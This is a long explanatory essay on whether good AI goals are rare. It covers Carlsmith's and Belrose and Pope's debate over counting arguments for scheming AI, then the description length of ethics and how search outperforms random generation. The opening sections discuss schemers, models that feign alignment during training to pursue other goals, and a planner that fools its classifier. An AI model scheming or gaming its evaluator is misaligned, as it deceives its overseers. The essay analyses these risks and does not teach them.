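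Here the count covers only the models left after training has eliminated those that perform badly. Carlsmith thinks the simpler argument, that good goals are a narrow target, fails because it ignores selection. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, yet factories build cars. In his version, he tries to explain why selection might not be enough to produce good goals.

Carlsmith divides the argument into two forms. The *strict counting argument* goes straight from the third line to the fourth. This works only if training is about equally likely to end at any of the individual models that earn high reward, which he doubts. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and Bob ate dinner at one of them, you might put the chance that he ate Chinese food at 91 per cent. But if Bob chooses a cuisine first and then a restaurant, and you know nothing about his tastes, 50 per cent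 looks more sensible, even though the restaurants are the same.

Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large imbalance in the number of goals. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't schemer-like. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts a network's weights in many small steps. If each step can rule out at least half of the remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million. He made up the ratio, but the arithmetic holds for any ratio of that size.

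But the steps help only if they push in a useful direction. A schemer and an honest model that both collect every coin get the same reward, so a million steps that select for reward alone won't separate them. Carlsmith hopes that something else will, such as the extra thinking a schemer has to do.

The *hazy counting argument* is the one that persuades Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of ways still matters, because Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to a possibility that depends on one peculiar goal, such as a model playing along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and suspects that he may find it persuasive partly because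 the people around him take scheming seriously. Nevertheless, in *Summing up "Scheming AIs"*, he traces much of the case for expecting schemers back to some form of counting.

### The case of overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. A neural network *overfits* when it memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. A network that does well on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them. So, according to the parody, there are "more" networks that overfit, and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

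Belrose and Pope count the possible solutions in an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. With 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all 992 training problems right. The share of those that also get at least half of the other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

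Picking out one complete assignment takes about 1.4 billion bits, and the 992 examples supply only about 14,000. Nearly everything else that led the network towards addition must have come from its inductive bias. The count was correct, but a forecast based on it would have been badly wrong.

Belrose and Pope argue that trained networks usually generalise even though training could reach networks that overfit. They cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who made some overfitting networks on purpose by rewarding a network for doing badly on examples outside its training set. It scored nearly perfectly in training and no better than chance on new examples. These bad networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Wider networks can represent more functions, most of them useless, but they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

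Belrose and Pope blame the expectation of schemers on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should treat all outcomes as equally likely. The rule works for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would expect dice to often balance on a corner. We would also have to give every event a probability of one half, because either it happens or it doesn't. They argue that without the rule there is little reason to expect schemers, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

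One reader answered that researchers avoided overfitting only after much work. Early attempts at training networks presumably went wrong in many ways, and expecting overfitting was sensible before the remedies existed. With scheming, we may be in the same position as those early researchers, possibly without their chance to try again. This seems right as a warning against using solved problems to predict unsolved ones, but it is weaker as a defence of the counting argument, because the remedies worked without reducing the number of bad networks.

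Other critics said that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions, because many more programs compute a simple function than a complex one. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A general rule that takes up 20 bits leaves 80 bits free to be anything, so 2^80 programs carry out that rule. A memorised table that takes up 90 bits leaves 10 free, so each table has 2^10 programs. If 2^50 different tables fit the training data, they outnumber the rule by 2^50 to one, but they have only 2^60 programs in total. The rule's programs therefore outnumber the tables' programs by about a million to one.

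A counting argument over programs can correctly predict that networks will generalise. One commenter on the essay thinks it still predicts bad goals, because a program that lets stray bits set its goal is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness". This is a better argument than the one in the parody, but the count now depends on which goals make for short programs and on whether training favours short programs.

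Carlsmith replied that a person who knew nothing about training should have given overfitting a good deal of weight, and that being wrong about it doesn't discredit the method. If Bob's town has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, you might guess that he spent last Saturday at the cinema. If you then find out that he played golf, you have learned something about Bob, but not much about where he eats. Likewise, if one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it is natural to start with a chance of about one in 1,000 for each, even though nobody designed the town to make them all equally likely to be the murderer.

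He agreed that the overfitting result could be direct evidence against scheming if it showed that training tends to produce a kind of model that excludes schemers. But he had not yet heard a convincing account of what that kind is. It can't just be models that behave consistently, because a schemer pursues the same goal during and after training. Given evidence that training makes schemers less likely, he would happily give the count much less attention.

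Carlsmith has a good case that ignorance shouldn't make anyone confident that there will be no schemers. Justifying the 0.1 per cent figure takes positive evidence about training, which refuting the principle of indifference can't provide. But the parody considerably weakens the strict argument. Knowing that most of the candidates that fit the training data have some defect was a poor guide to the answer in the one case researchers have been able to check many times.

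Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI had a "goal slot" that drove the rest of its behaviour, his rule might allow a count of goals. Belrose and Pope think instead that an AI learns many habits, and that a goal is our summary of them. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, but it wouldn't make the system scheme against the hospital's lawyers. Carlsmith replies that people do have goals that explain what they do, as when someone buys a flight to New York because they want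 to go there, and that AIs that plan as well as people may have them too.

### Bertrand's chords

The disagreement over functions, programs and goals is an instance of an old puzzle in probability, named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its three corners on the circle. If someone draws a *chord* (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides?

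| How to draw the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two points on the circle and join them. | Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The second point must fall on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. | 1/3 |
| Pick a radius and a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. | The point must lie in the half of the radius nearer the centre. | 1/2 |
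| Pick a point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. | The point must lie in an inner circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. | 1/4 |

All three calculations are correct. Each method spreads chords evenly by one measurement and therefore unevenly by the others. A circle has more area far from its centre than near it, so picking midpoints evenly across the circle gives more short chords than picking points evenly along a radius. There are infinitely many chords of both kinds, so we can't tell by counting whether long or short ones are more common. We need a *measure*, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the space, and the phrase "at random" doesn't specify one.

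The claim that "most possible goals are unfriendly" also lacks a measure. Carlsmith notes that the space of goals seems infinite and so calls for one, and that he uses "count" loosely. He adds that a real computer allows only finitely many settings of a network's weights, so those could literally be counted. But the count wouldn't predict what training produces, because training doesn't pick settings evenly. We can find the right measure for chords by asking how someone is actually drawing them, and for AI by looking at how developers train it.

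In a 2026 online discussion, a defender of counting arguments replied that the choice of measure hardly matters. He argued that friendly goals take up a tiny part of the space under almost any natural measure, and that making them common would require putting a lot of specific information about human welfare into the measure. He asked whether people who plead ignorance would also give even odds that a superintelligence will spend its time building anime cat-girls. If they wouldn't, he reasoned, they accept that an arbitrary goal is improbable, and friendliness looks just as arbitrary when nothing in the measure refers to people.

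The rejoinder is somewhat persuasive, because Bertrand's three answers differ only by a factor of two, and a disagreement of that size wouldn't make a goal with one chance in 10^100 likely. The opponent called the rejoinder a counting argument about counting arguments and argued for studying the process that selects goals, observing that actual mice have legs even though most conceivable creatures as clever as a mouse have none.

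Friendly goals may well be rare under every measure that contains no information about people. But developers train AI systems on enormous quantities of human writing and then reward them for responses that people approve of, so the distribution that training produces contains a great deal of information about people. Some of this information may be the wrong kind, or may not affect the machine's goals. That depends on the training and can't be determined from a measure chosen in advance.

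### How many bits, and who supplies them

A count can give the minimum amount of selection a method must provide. If one machine in 10^100 is friendly under some measure, a method that starts from that measure must supply about 332 bits of selection to be confident of getting one. This rules out some proposals, such as building complete machines at random and testing them one by one, which would never finish however good the test was.

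The same defender of counting arguments offered some figures, which he said were just the first that came into his head. He put the chance that a random superintelligent neural network would be friendly at one in 10^9999. He raised it to about 20 per cent if developers started from a pretrained model, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. He thought that counting arguments tell us something, but that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the odds.

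His starting odds of one in 10^9999 are not as hopeless as they look, because overcoming them takes about 33,000 bits of information, which would fit in a text file of about four kilobytes. On his figures, the pretrained model supplies nearly all of those bits, and further training adds just over one. Someone who put the final chance at 1 per cent instead of 50 would differ from him by fewer than six bits, and the two could agree completely about the 33,000 without resolving any of their disagreement.

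## Does ethics have a short description?

One short rule provided all 415 bits of selection the hospital robot needed, because the robot could recognise the forbidden action in every situation. If somebody could write down real ethics as briefly, the number of possible behaviours would matter much less. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether this is possible, mostly without computers in mind.

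### What brevity is worth

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Here the object is an ethical standard, which we can treat as a program that takes a situation and an action and outputs whether the action is acceptable. There are 2^*k* strings of *k* bits, so if some *k*-bit program gives the right verdicts, a search over programs instead of behaviours has about 2^*k* candidates, however many situations the machine can meet.

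Most behaviours have no short description. Writing out the robot's whole table takes 2,000 bits, so there are 2^2000 possible tables. Fewer than 2^1990 programs are shorter than 1,990 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can have a program that short. Tables with a 30-bit program are extremely rare, but a search that tried the shortest programs first would reach any one of them within about two billion attempts.

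How hard a description is to find still depends on what the searcher knows. Blind trial and error can't find even a 300-bit program among some 10^90 candidates, but a programmer who knows what to write can produce a description of a few megabytes, which is small for commercial software.

The length of a description depends on the programming language. Anyone can design a language in which one symbol stands for the whole of Kant's ethics. The shortest descriptions in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one can begin with an interpreter for the other, but the interpreter may be longer than the description.

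No program can compute the description length of every string. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. Somebody could build it into a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose description length exceeds a million bits. That longer program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So a short program for ethics would prove that ethics has a short description, but failed attempts to find one can't prove that its description is long.

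### Virtue without a formula

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, follows Aristotle in holding that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. He describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require. He argues that this sensitivity can't be explained as deduction from a universal principle and the facts of the case, because any code, however subtle, will sometimes seem wrong to its own author when applied mechanically. On McDowell's account, this can happen even if the author hasn't changed his mind, because no formula could have captured the author's view.

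McDowell gives the example of a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for the friend explains the act, but other concerns might have applied too, and a good person sees which fact matters most. A code of ethics would have to rank such concerns in advance for every possible situation, and McDowell denies that anyone can do this.

McDowell thinks people resist this conclusion because they misunderstand what following a rule involves. In an example from Wittgenstein, someone told to keep adding 2 gets everything right up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, believing he is doing the same as before. His earlier answers fitted both the normal understanding of the instruction and this odd one. McDowell thinks we needn't worry that our friends will do this, but that our confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. People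 need that sense even to apply a formula, so he sees no reason to insist that a formula must lie behind every moral judgment.

McDowell's thesis rules out a code that people could write down and apply mechanically, but it leaves engineers room for a program the length of a description of whatever goes on in a virtuous person's head. A machine that can face only finitely many situations always has a finite description, since a complete table of its responses would be one. McDowell also allows that a physiological mechanism could give scientific grounds for predicting that someone repeatedly adding 2 won't go astray at 1000. He thinks such an account would leave something out, since a person might write 1002 and 1004 while feeling that habit had taken over from reason. An engineer who only wants acceptable behaviour doesn't need the machine to feel guided by reason, and would accept a working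 model of the mechanism as a description.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects to the engineer's aim. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that reproduces the advice of ethics experts, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow finds this shallow however good the advice is, because the decision belongs to Adam in a way that a mortgage calculation doesn't belong to a borrower. If the right act depends on who is acting, a program needs facts about that person as input, but its rule need not be any longer. Sparrow's objection to Adam handing over the decision would apply to a program of any length.

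### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends *particularism*, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a stock of principles. His main argument starts from *holism* about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains holism with the example that a remark's being funny may be a reason to make it on one occasion, a reason to keep quiet on another, and no reason at all on a third. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Jackson, 2016) recounts two more of Dancy's examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the lender had stolen it. Pain normally counts against an act, but not when a father has to take a pin out of his daughter's heel and can't do it painlessly.

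Particularists conclude from such cases that, as Berker puts it in *Particular Reasons*, no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all the moral truths.

Generalists, who believe in moral principles, reply that rules may determine when the same fact counts for an act and when it counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a reading of Kant that combines holism with such a rule. On this reading, someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when the act is consistent with Kant's supreme principle and counts for nothing otherwise.

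A toy calculation shows how large the gap is between holism and particularism. Suppose moral verdicts depend on 20 yes-or-no features of an act, such as whether it breaks a promise or causes pain, and that it takes 10 bits to record the weight of each feature or combination of features.

| How the features work | What a code must list | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each always counts the same way | 20 weights | 200 |
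| Any two can change each other's force | 210 weights | 2,100 |
| Any three can also do so together | 1,350 weights | 13,500 |
| They follow no pattern | a verdict for each combination | 1,048,576 |

The stolen book example requires only the second row. Borrowing the book counts in favour of returning it, and an extra entry for "borrowed and stolen" cancels that reason. Dancy's examples show that the first row is too simple, but particularism requires something at least as complex as the last row, with an endless list of features.

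Dancy answers that if reasons behave holistically, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness were pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that pleasure without malice is always good, even though pleasure's force as a reason would still depend on whether malice was present. Berker raises a different objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Particularists say that a reason "counts in favour" of an act but deny that any finite rule states how reasons combine into a verdict. He argues that without such a rule, it is hard to say what "counting in favour" means.

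Particularists are also motivated by the history of ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that brilliant philosophers have looked for true moral principles throughout that history, and that none of their proposals has won wide agreement. This is some evidence against a description of a sentence or two, but only weak evidence against a description of 13,500 bits, which would be a couple of dense pages of numbers that no philosopher has tried to write.

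### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky argues that ethics has a description, but a long one. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It has no mind and understands no English. Its user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building where their elderly mother is trapped. The user identifies her to the device with a photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

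Each patch to the wish prevents one disaster and leaves others possible. The user wants the mother alive, healthy and not traumatised. The user would give up the family dog to save her but wouldn't trade another person's life for hers, though they might hesitate to refuse if that person were a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Since the brain is finite, he accepts that some finite program would reproduce all of a person's judgments. But he expects that program to be large, because people value many things that don't all reduce to happiness or any other single thing.

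In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky explained that the essay is about how much information a machine would need in order to want what people want. He was not claiming that a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values. Whether language models have since refuted his wider argument is a separate dispute.

Yudkowsky compares the patches to programming a calculator by entering sums one at a time, first fifteen plus fifteen, then fifteen plus sixteen. The comparison is awkward for him because that list never ends, yet addition has a very short program. A growing list of patches shows that someone is describing cases one by one, but the underlying rule might still be short. His better evidence is that each new circumstance seems to involve a value that the earlier ones did not.

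The length of a safe wish also depends on how unlikely the requested outcome is. Suppose firefighters have a one in ten chance of carrying the mother out alive within twenty minutes, and an explosion has a one in 100,000 chance of throwing her out. A user who asks only to have her outside by then will get the firefighters about 10,000 times as often as the explosion. A user who asks for the greatest possible distance loses this advantage. The modest wish can be short and still fairly safe because the most likely ways of fulfilling it also meet the conditions it leaves unstated. This no longer holds when the wish is for something that hardly ever happens, and Yudkowsky thinks the problem is worse for wishes that reach further into the future or affect more of the world.

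### One principle, seven, or a pattern

The shortest ethical theories consist of one principle. "Maximize impersonal happiness" has 29 characters, which is 232 bits at eight bits per character. Kant's instruction to act only on maxims that one could will as universal law is about twice as long.

Consequentialists often distinguish a *standard*, which explains why acts are right, from a *guide*, which people can use to make decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "buy low and sell high", which explains what success on the stock market is, with "have a diversified portfolio", which an investor can follow. A machine might therefore have a very short standard and still need a long list of guides if it has to act quickly. A harder problem is whether any short standard is correct. In 1929 A. C. Ewing argued that consequentialism and duty-based ethics were the only plausible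 principled accounts of morality, that neither was defensible, and that morality was therefore unprincipled.

A year later W. D. Ross proposed seven basic duties instead of a single principle: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. Each always counts in favour of an act, but another duty may outweigh it. Ross didn't think the duties had a fixed order of importance. Helping in a serious emergency outweighs keeping a trivial promise, but keeping a solemn promise outweighs doing a trivial favour. A fixed order would have added only about 12 bits to the description, since seven items have 5,040 possible orders. Ross didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do all things considered, so his list is short partly because it leaves out how to weigh the duties against each other.

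The most general argument for a compact ethics is based on how people learn moral words, and it doesn't identify any principles. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) describe someone who judges an act wrong on hearing that it broke a promise, right on learning that it saved a life, and wrong again on learning that it cost many more lives. The person bases each judgment on ordinary factual information. People learn words such as "right" from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones. If right acts had no factual pattern in common, learning from the old cases would not prepare people to judge the new ones. So there must be a pattern that learners have picked up, even if none of them can state it.

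The hospital robot shows why the argument is appealing. If its forbidden actions follow no pattern, a learner who has seen 999 rows of the table still has only a one in four chance of guessing the forbidden action in the last row. People do much better than that with unfamiliar moral cases.

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two cases can't differ morally without differing in some other way, so a giant table matching every possible set of facts to a verdict exists in theory. Both sides agree that this table isn't a principle, since it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing, so it wouldn't count as the pattern. The pattern argument implies that the table can be shortened.

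McDowell answered this sort of argument two decades earlier. A pupil who is shown what to do in a few instances, and told something about why, can then carry on alone. This is remarkable, but a hidden formula would make it no less so, because the pupil would have to guess the formula from the same few instances. McDowell prefers to say that such teaching changes which similarities people notice, when they share a human nature and a way of life. Dancy also accepts that people learn from cases. According to *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (Smith, 2006), Dancy thinks a principle can remind people of the kind of importance a feature can have.

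Particularists often say that right acts are *shapeless*, meaning that no factual pattern unites them. Tsu argues in *Shapelessness and predication* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith give no compelling reason to reject this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weaker claim, that the meaning of moral words contains no factual pattern, from a stronger one, that the acts those words apply to have no such pattern. Someone could accept the weaker claim and still find a pattern by studying the acts. Only the stronger claim rules out a short factual description, and establishing it would take more than reflection on moral concepts. Wise people may simply see what is right, but that does not show there is no pattern, because people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, and grammar may still have rules.

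Specifying what the learner starts with resolves part of the disagreement. *Conditional* Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another as input. If the input is a complete human being, a description of ethics may need little more than some examples and a bit of talk, but with no input it must also include whatever makes people notice the same similarities. McDowell's answer explains how pupils manage without a formula, but it relies on a great deal of information they already have. A machine that lacks this information has to get it from somewhere. How many examples it would need is a separate question.

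### Long words in short rules

A rule against harming people is short, as Allen and colleagues' example showed, because its words carry a lot of meaning that the rule doesn't spell out. *Do androids dream of being good people?* raises the same problem for Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The robot must recognise decoys, such as a humanoid machine that pretends to be a child. It must look far enough ahead that it can't evade the law by arranging a death for next week. A child-care robot would also have to compare the pleasure of a game with that of a sweet, and also consider health and education. Its programmers would probably combine these using rather arbitrary weights.

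The full description is therefore the principle plus all the concepts it uses. This is less of a problem if the machine needs many of those concepts anyway. A delivery robot must recognise people to steer around them, so a rule about people can reuse that concept, adding almost no length. The rule is short conditional on the rest of the robot's software.

But moral uses of a concept require more than steering does. Yudkowsky asks whether a frozen head is a person and how much a chimpanzee is worth, and a navigation system can work without answering either question. "Harm" is even harder to define because, although a robot can learn from ordinary facts what breaks a bone, surgeons cut people open to help them, and a fair competition leaves the losers worse off without wronging them. Deciding which setbacks count as harm requires some of the judgment that the short rule was supposed to supply.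 So if a theory's one-line principle contains words like "harm", much of its ethics is probably in the definitions.

### The genome as an upper limit

The size of the human genome seems to limit how long a description of the inborn part of human morality could be. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits, so the genome contains about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. If that is enough to build a person who becomes a moral adult, the inborn part of morality can't take more than that to describe. It presumably takes much less, because the genome also has to encode the rest of the body, including livers and bones.

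One objection is that nobody is born knowing what a promise or a mortgage is. Upbringing and culture supply much of the content of an adult's morality, so a description of that morality has to include what they add. A rough guess at the size of the addition is about 150 megabytes. This assumes that a child hears two hours of speech a day at 150 words a minute, which is about 118 million words by the age of 18, and that each word carries 10 bits. The estimate leaves out everything the child sees, but it includes speech that has nothing to do with morality. The description has to include this content even though people with human genomes created culture, because which culture they created depended on accidents of history.

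The genome is also a program in an unusual language. Running it takes a fertilised egg and a womb, which the 750 megabytes do not include. Rewriting it for a computer would mean adding a description of enough chemistry to grow a brain, or finding a shorter way to get the same result.

Even with these additions, the argument makes it hard to believe that human morality is infinitely complicated or too big for an ordinary computer to store, but it doesn't support much stronger claims. A ceiling of several billion bits is compatible with an ethics of one page or a million pages, and blind search would fail at lengths far shorter than one page. The ceiling also applies only to the morality people actually have. The same kind of genome produces saints and sadists, so picking out the saint's judgments would take further bits. If human values are badly mistaken, the ceiling doesn't limit how long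 a description of the correct ones could be.

### Elegant codes and monstrous ones

Brown and Ventura considered using algorithmic information theory to assess ethical systems as if they were works of art. Their ideal is a short legal code that sums up many cases and settles ordinary disputes with little extra work. The conditional complexity of a judgment should be small, given the code, the commentary on it and the evidence. They would call a new code novel if knowing the existing codes didn't shorten its description. To measure value, they looked to *logical depth*, the time that the shortest programs for an object take to run, which would be high for a code that condenses a lot of thought into a short text.

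They also explained that these measures are impractical because none of them is computable. Ordinary file-compression software can estimate novelty, but the only evidence of depth is a short program that takes a long time to run, and a faster program of similar length may produce the same output. Someone could fake depth with a program that wastes an enormous number of steps before doing something trivial. In general, nobody can examine a program and be sure it isn't doing this.

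Even perfect measurements of complexity wouldn't show which ethical codes are good. Brown and Ventura observe that "kill all who oppose us" is very short. A criminal code that turns every day in prison into a week is about as complex as the original, and so is a property code that reverses every verdict. Anyone searching through short programs would therefore find a good code and its exact opposite at almost the same length, and would need some other way to tell them apart.

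One way is to accept only codes that agree with past decisions. Brown and Ventura dislike this because it gives up the novelty they were looking for. A worse drawback, which one of their own examples suggests, is that a program trained on laws and cases that take slavery for granted might compress them very well and produce sophisticated reasons for freeing one group of slaves and keeping another in bondage. Nothing in the measures would steer it away from accepting slavery. Brown and Ventura suggest running large simulations instead, for example of self-driving cars with different ethical systems in difficult traffic, and comparing the results for fairness, though somebody would still have to decide which results were fair.

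## When does a search do better than random generation?

Brown and Ventura's simulations would give every ethical code a score, feedback that a monkey typing at random doesn't get. If a searcher can tell a near miss from a hopeless failure, the average of 1/*p* draws no longer applies, and the length of the search may depend little on the number of candidates.

The hospital robot shows how large the difference between search and random generation can be. Only about one in 10^125 of the robot's possible behaviours is faultless. Suppose its engineers can show any behaviour to an inspector who knows which action is forbidden in each of the 1,000 situations.

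| What the inspector reports | Behaviours the engineers must test |
|---|---|
| Whether the behaviour is faultless | about 10^125 |
| How many of its actions are forbidden | at most 1,001 |
| Which of its actions are forbidden | at most 2 |

If the inspector reports the number of mistakes, the engineers can start with any behaviour and change the action in one situation at a time. If the number falls, they have corrected a mistake and keep the change. Otherwise the old action was permissible, and they put it back. After 1,000 changes no mistakes remain. If the inspector points out the forbidden actions, the engineers can replace them all at once, and any other action will be permissible because each situation has only one forbidden action.

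The inspector must already know right from wrong, and has to judge 1,000 actions for each behaviour, or about a million for 1,001 behaviours. Feedback makes it possible to search such a huge space only if someone can provide that feedback.

### Keeping the near misses

The zoologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known illustration of such a search in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His target was a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters including the spaces. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar can produce 27^28 strings of that length, or about 10^40. A program generating a billion random strings a second would take about 4 × 10^23 years on average to produce the target.

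Dawkins's program started with a random string and made copies of it with occasional random errors. It kept the copy that most resembled the target, copied that one, and repeated the process, which Dawkins called *cumulative selection*. In three runs it reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations. If each generation had 100 copies, 43 generations would produce 4,300 strings.

In each round of a simplified version of the program, a typist retypes the wrong characters at random and leaves the right ones alone. Each wrong character has a one in 27 chance of coming right in any round, so it takes 27 rounds on average, and the last of the 28 comes right after about 105. A typist who retypes all 28 characters every round has to get them all right at once, which takes an average of 27²⁸ rounds.

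Cumulative selection works only if partial success is visible. If the program could detect only the exact phrase, a string with 27 correct characters would score the same as one with none, and the program would do no better than random typing. Small changes must also tend to make small differences to the score. If changing one character altered the score as much as changing all of them, the best copy would be no better a starting point than a new random string. Training a neural network by small adjustments to its weights depends on similar conditions.

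The second condition can fail even in simple moral problems. Suppose two robots share a corridor and both keep left, which avoids collisions but blocks a ward door. It would be better if both kept right, but if only one switches, they collide. Engineers who change one robot at a time and keep only the improvements will never get both to keep right. Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example, a mind without boredom, where removing one component from a goal supposedly destroys nearly all the value.

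Dawkins warned that his program was misleading as a model of evolution, because it compares every string with a distant target and evolution has no such target. The same feature limits its relevance to machine ethics. A programmer who could write the ideal behaviour into the scoring procedure could install that behaviour in the robot directly. A search is therefore worth running only if it can score candidates without comparing them to the finished answer.

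### Breeding strategies

In 1987, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a search that had no target answer. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, he looked for good ways to play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a given round by defecting, but over many rounds two cooperators score much more than two defectors.

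Axelrod's strategies based each move on the previous three rounds. Three rounds can play out in 64 ways, so specifying a response to each takes 64 bits, plus six bits for an imaginary history to start from. That gives 2^70 strategies, or about 10^21. He searched them with a *genetic algorithm*, a method that imitates breeding. It began with 20 random strategies, and each one played games of 151 rounds against eight programs from his earlier tournament. High scorers had more offspring, which combined parts of two parents' codes with occasional random changes. A run lasted 50 generations, so it tested about 1,000 strategies.

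In most of Axelrod's 40 runs, the final strategies resembled Tit for Tat, the winner of his tournaments, and scored about as well. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In 11 runs, the strategies did substantially better than Tit for Tat. They defected at the start and returned to cooperation if the other player's reaction showed that it couldn't be exploited.

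Many of the 10^21 codes play identically, so finding something as good as Tit for Tat in 1,000 tries is less remarkable than it sounds. Tit for Tat repeats the other player's moves, so only 16 of the 64 histories can occur when it plays. The responses to the other 48 can be anything, so at least 2^48 codes play exactly like Tit for Tat. That is about one code in four million, so finding one takes about 22 bits of selection instead of 70. Random generation would have needed at most about four million draws on average to find Tit for Tat itself, and fewer to find something close to it. Axelrod's method probably still did far better than chance, but on a much smaller problem than the size of the space suggests.

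The 11 high-scoring runs matter more for ethics. Unlike Tit for Tat, the strategies from these runs defected first, because the search selected for points and one of the eight opponents was easy to exploit. When Axelrod used the same method but had the evolving strategies play one another, cooperation declined at first, then recovered after ten or twenty generations as strategies that reciprocated cooperation spread.

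### Proteins, minds and goodness

Biological evolution is the usual example of a search that finds rare things, and Gyges uses it against counting arguments about AI. Creationist counting arguments calculate the chance of a protein appearing all at once, and leave out the generations in between. They count the possible sequences, estimate that perhaps one in 10^77 or 10^150 would work, and conclude that no natural process could have found one. A popular version compares a protein assembling itself to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747.

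Gyges replies to the creationists that mutation is random but selection isn't, so each generation tends to keep what worked in the last. Gyges adds that things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so it is fairly easy to get from one to the other, although either would be extremely hard to produce from scratch.

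On this view, AI developers are in a similar position because they start from human data and existing systems and change those systems in fairly small steps. Gyges thinks this could go suddenly wrong only if researchers badly misjudged how much they had changed or how well they understood what they started with.

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that rare things can't be found, but a much weaker reason to expect good machines. Gyges describes fitness as "that which tends to propagate", and by that standard a tapeworm succeeds as much as a nurse does. Ethics has a different standard, so a search can do very well at what it selects for and still produce something bad, as Axelrod's exploiters show. Gyges partly concedes this, noting that training on human concerns doesn't settle how hard it is to get good values, because some values that concern humans are bad for them.

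Evolution could also continue after a mistake killed an organism. Stenseke (2023) points out in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that a machine can learn by trial and error in a simulated game, but that some errors in the real world would be catastrophic. Developers can run more of the trials in simulations, as long as the simulations represent the relevant parts of the world accurately.

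### When no method beats chance

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published one of several results known as *no-free-lunch theorems*. It covers search methods that never test the same candidate twice. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, every such method has the same chance of finding good scores within a given number of tests. This includes random generation without repeats, so a search can do better than that on some assignments, but not on average over all of them.

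On average across all the possibilities, a search that moves towards good scores does no better than one that moves away from them. Suppose there are three behaviours, A, B and C, and each may be acceptable or unacceptable, which gives eight possibilities. If a searcher tests A and finds it unacceptable, four possibilities remain. B is acceptable in two of these, and C is also acceptable in two, so the result doesn't help the searcher choose which to test next. The same is true after any result and with any number of behaviours.

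Montañez's *The Famine of Forte* gives a related bound. If a random draw hits the target with probability *p*, a given method can reach a success rate of *q* or more on at most a fraction *p*/*q* of all possible search problems with targets of that size, because its average success rate across them can't exceed *p*. For the hospital robot, a method that finds a faultless behaviour half the time can do so for at most two in 10^125 of the problems with equally large targets.

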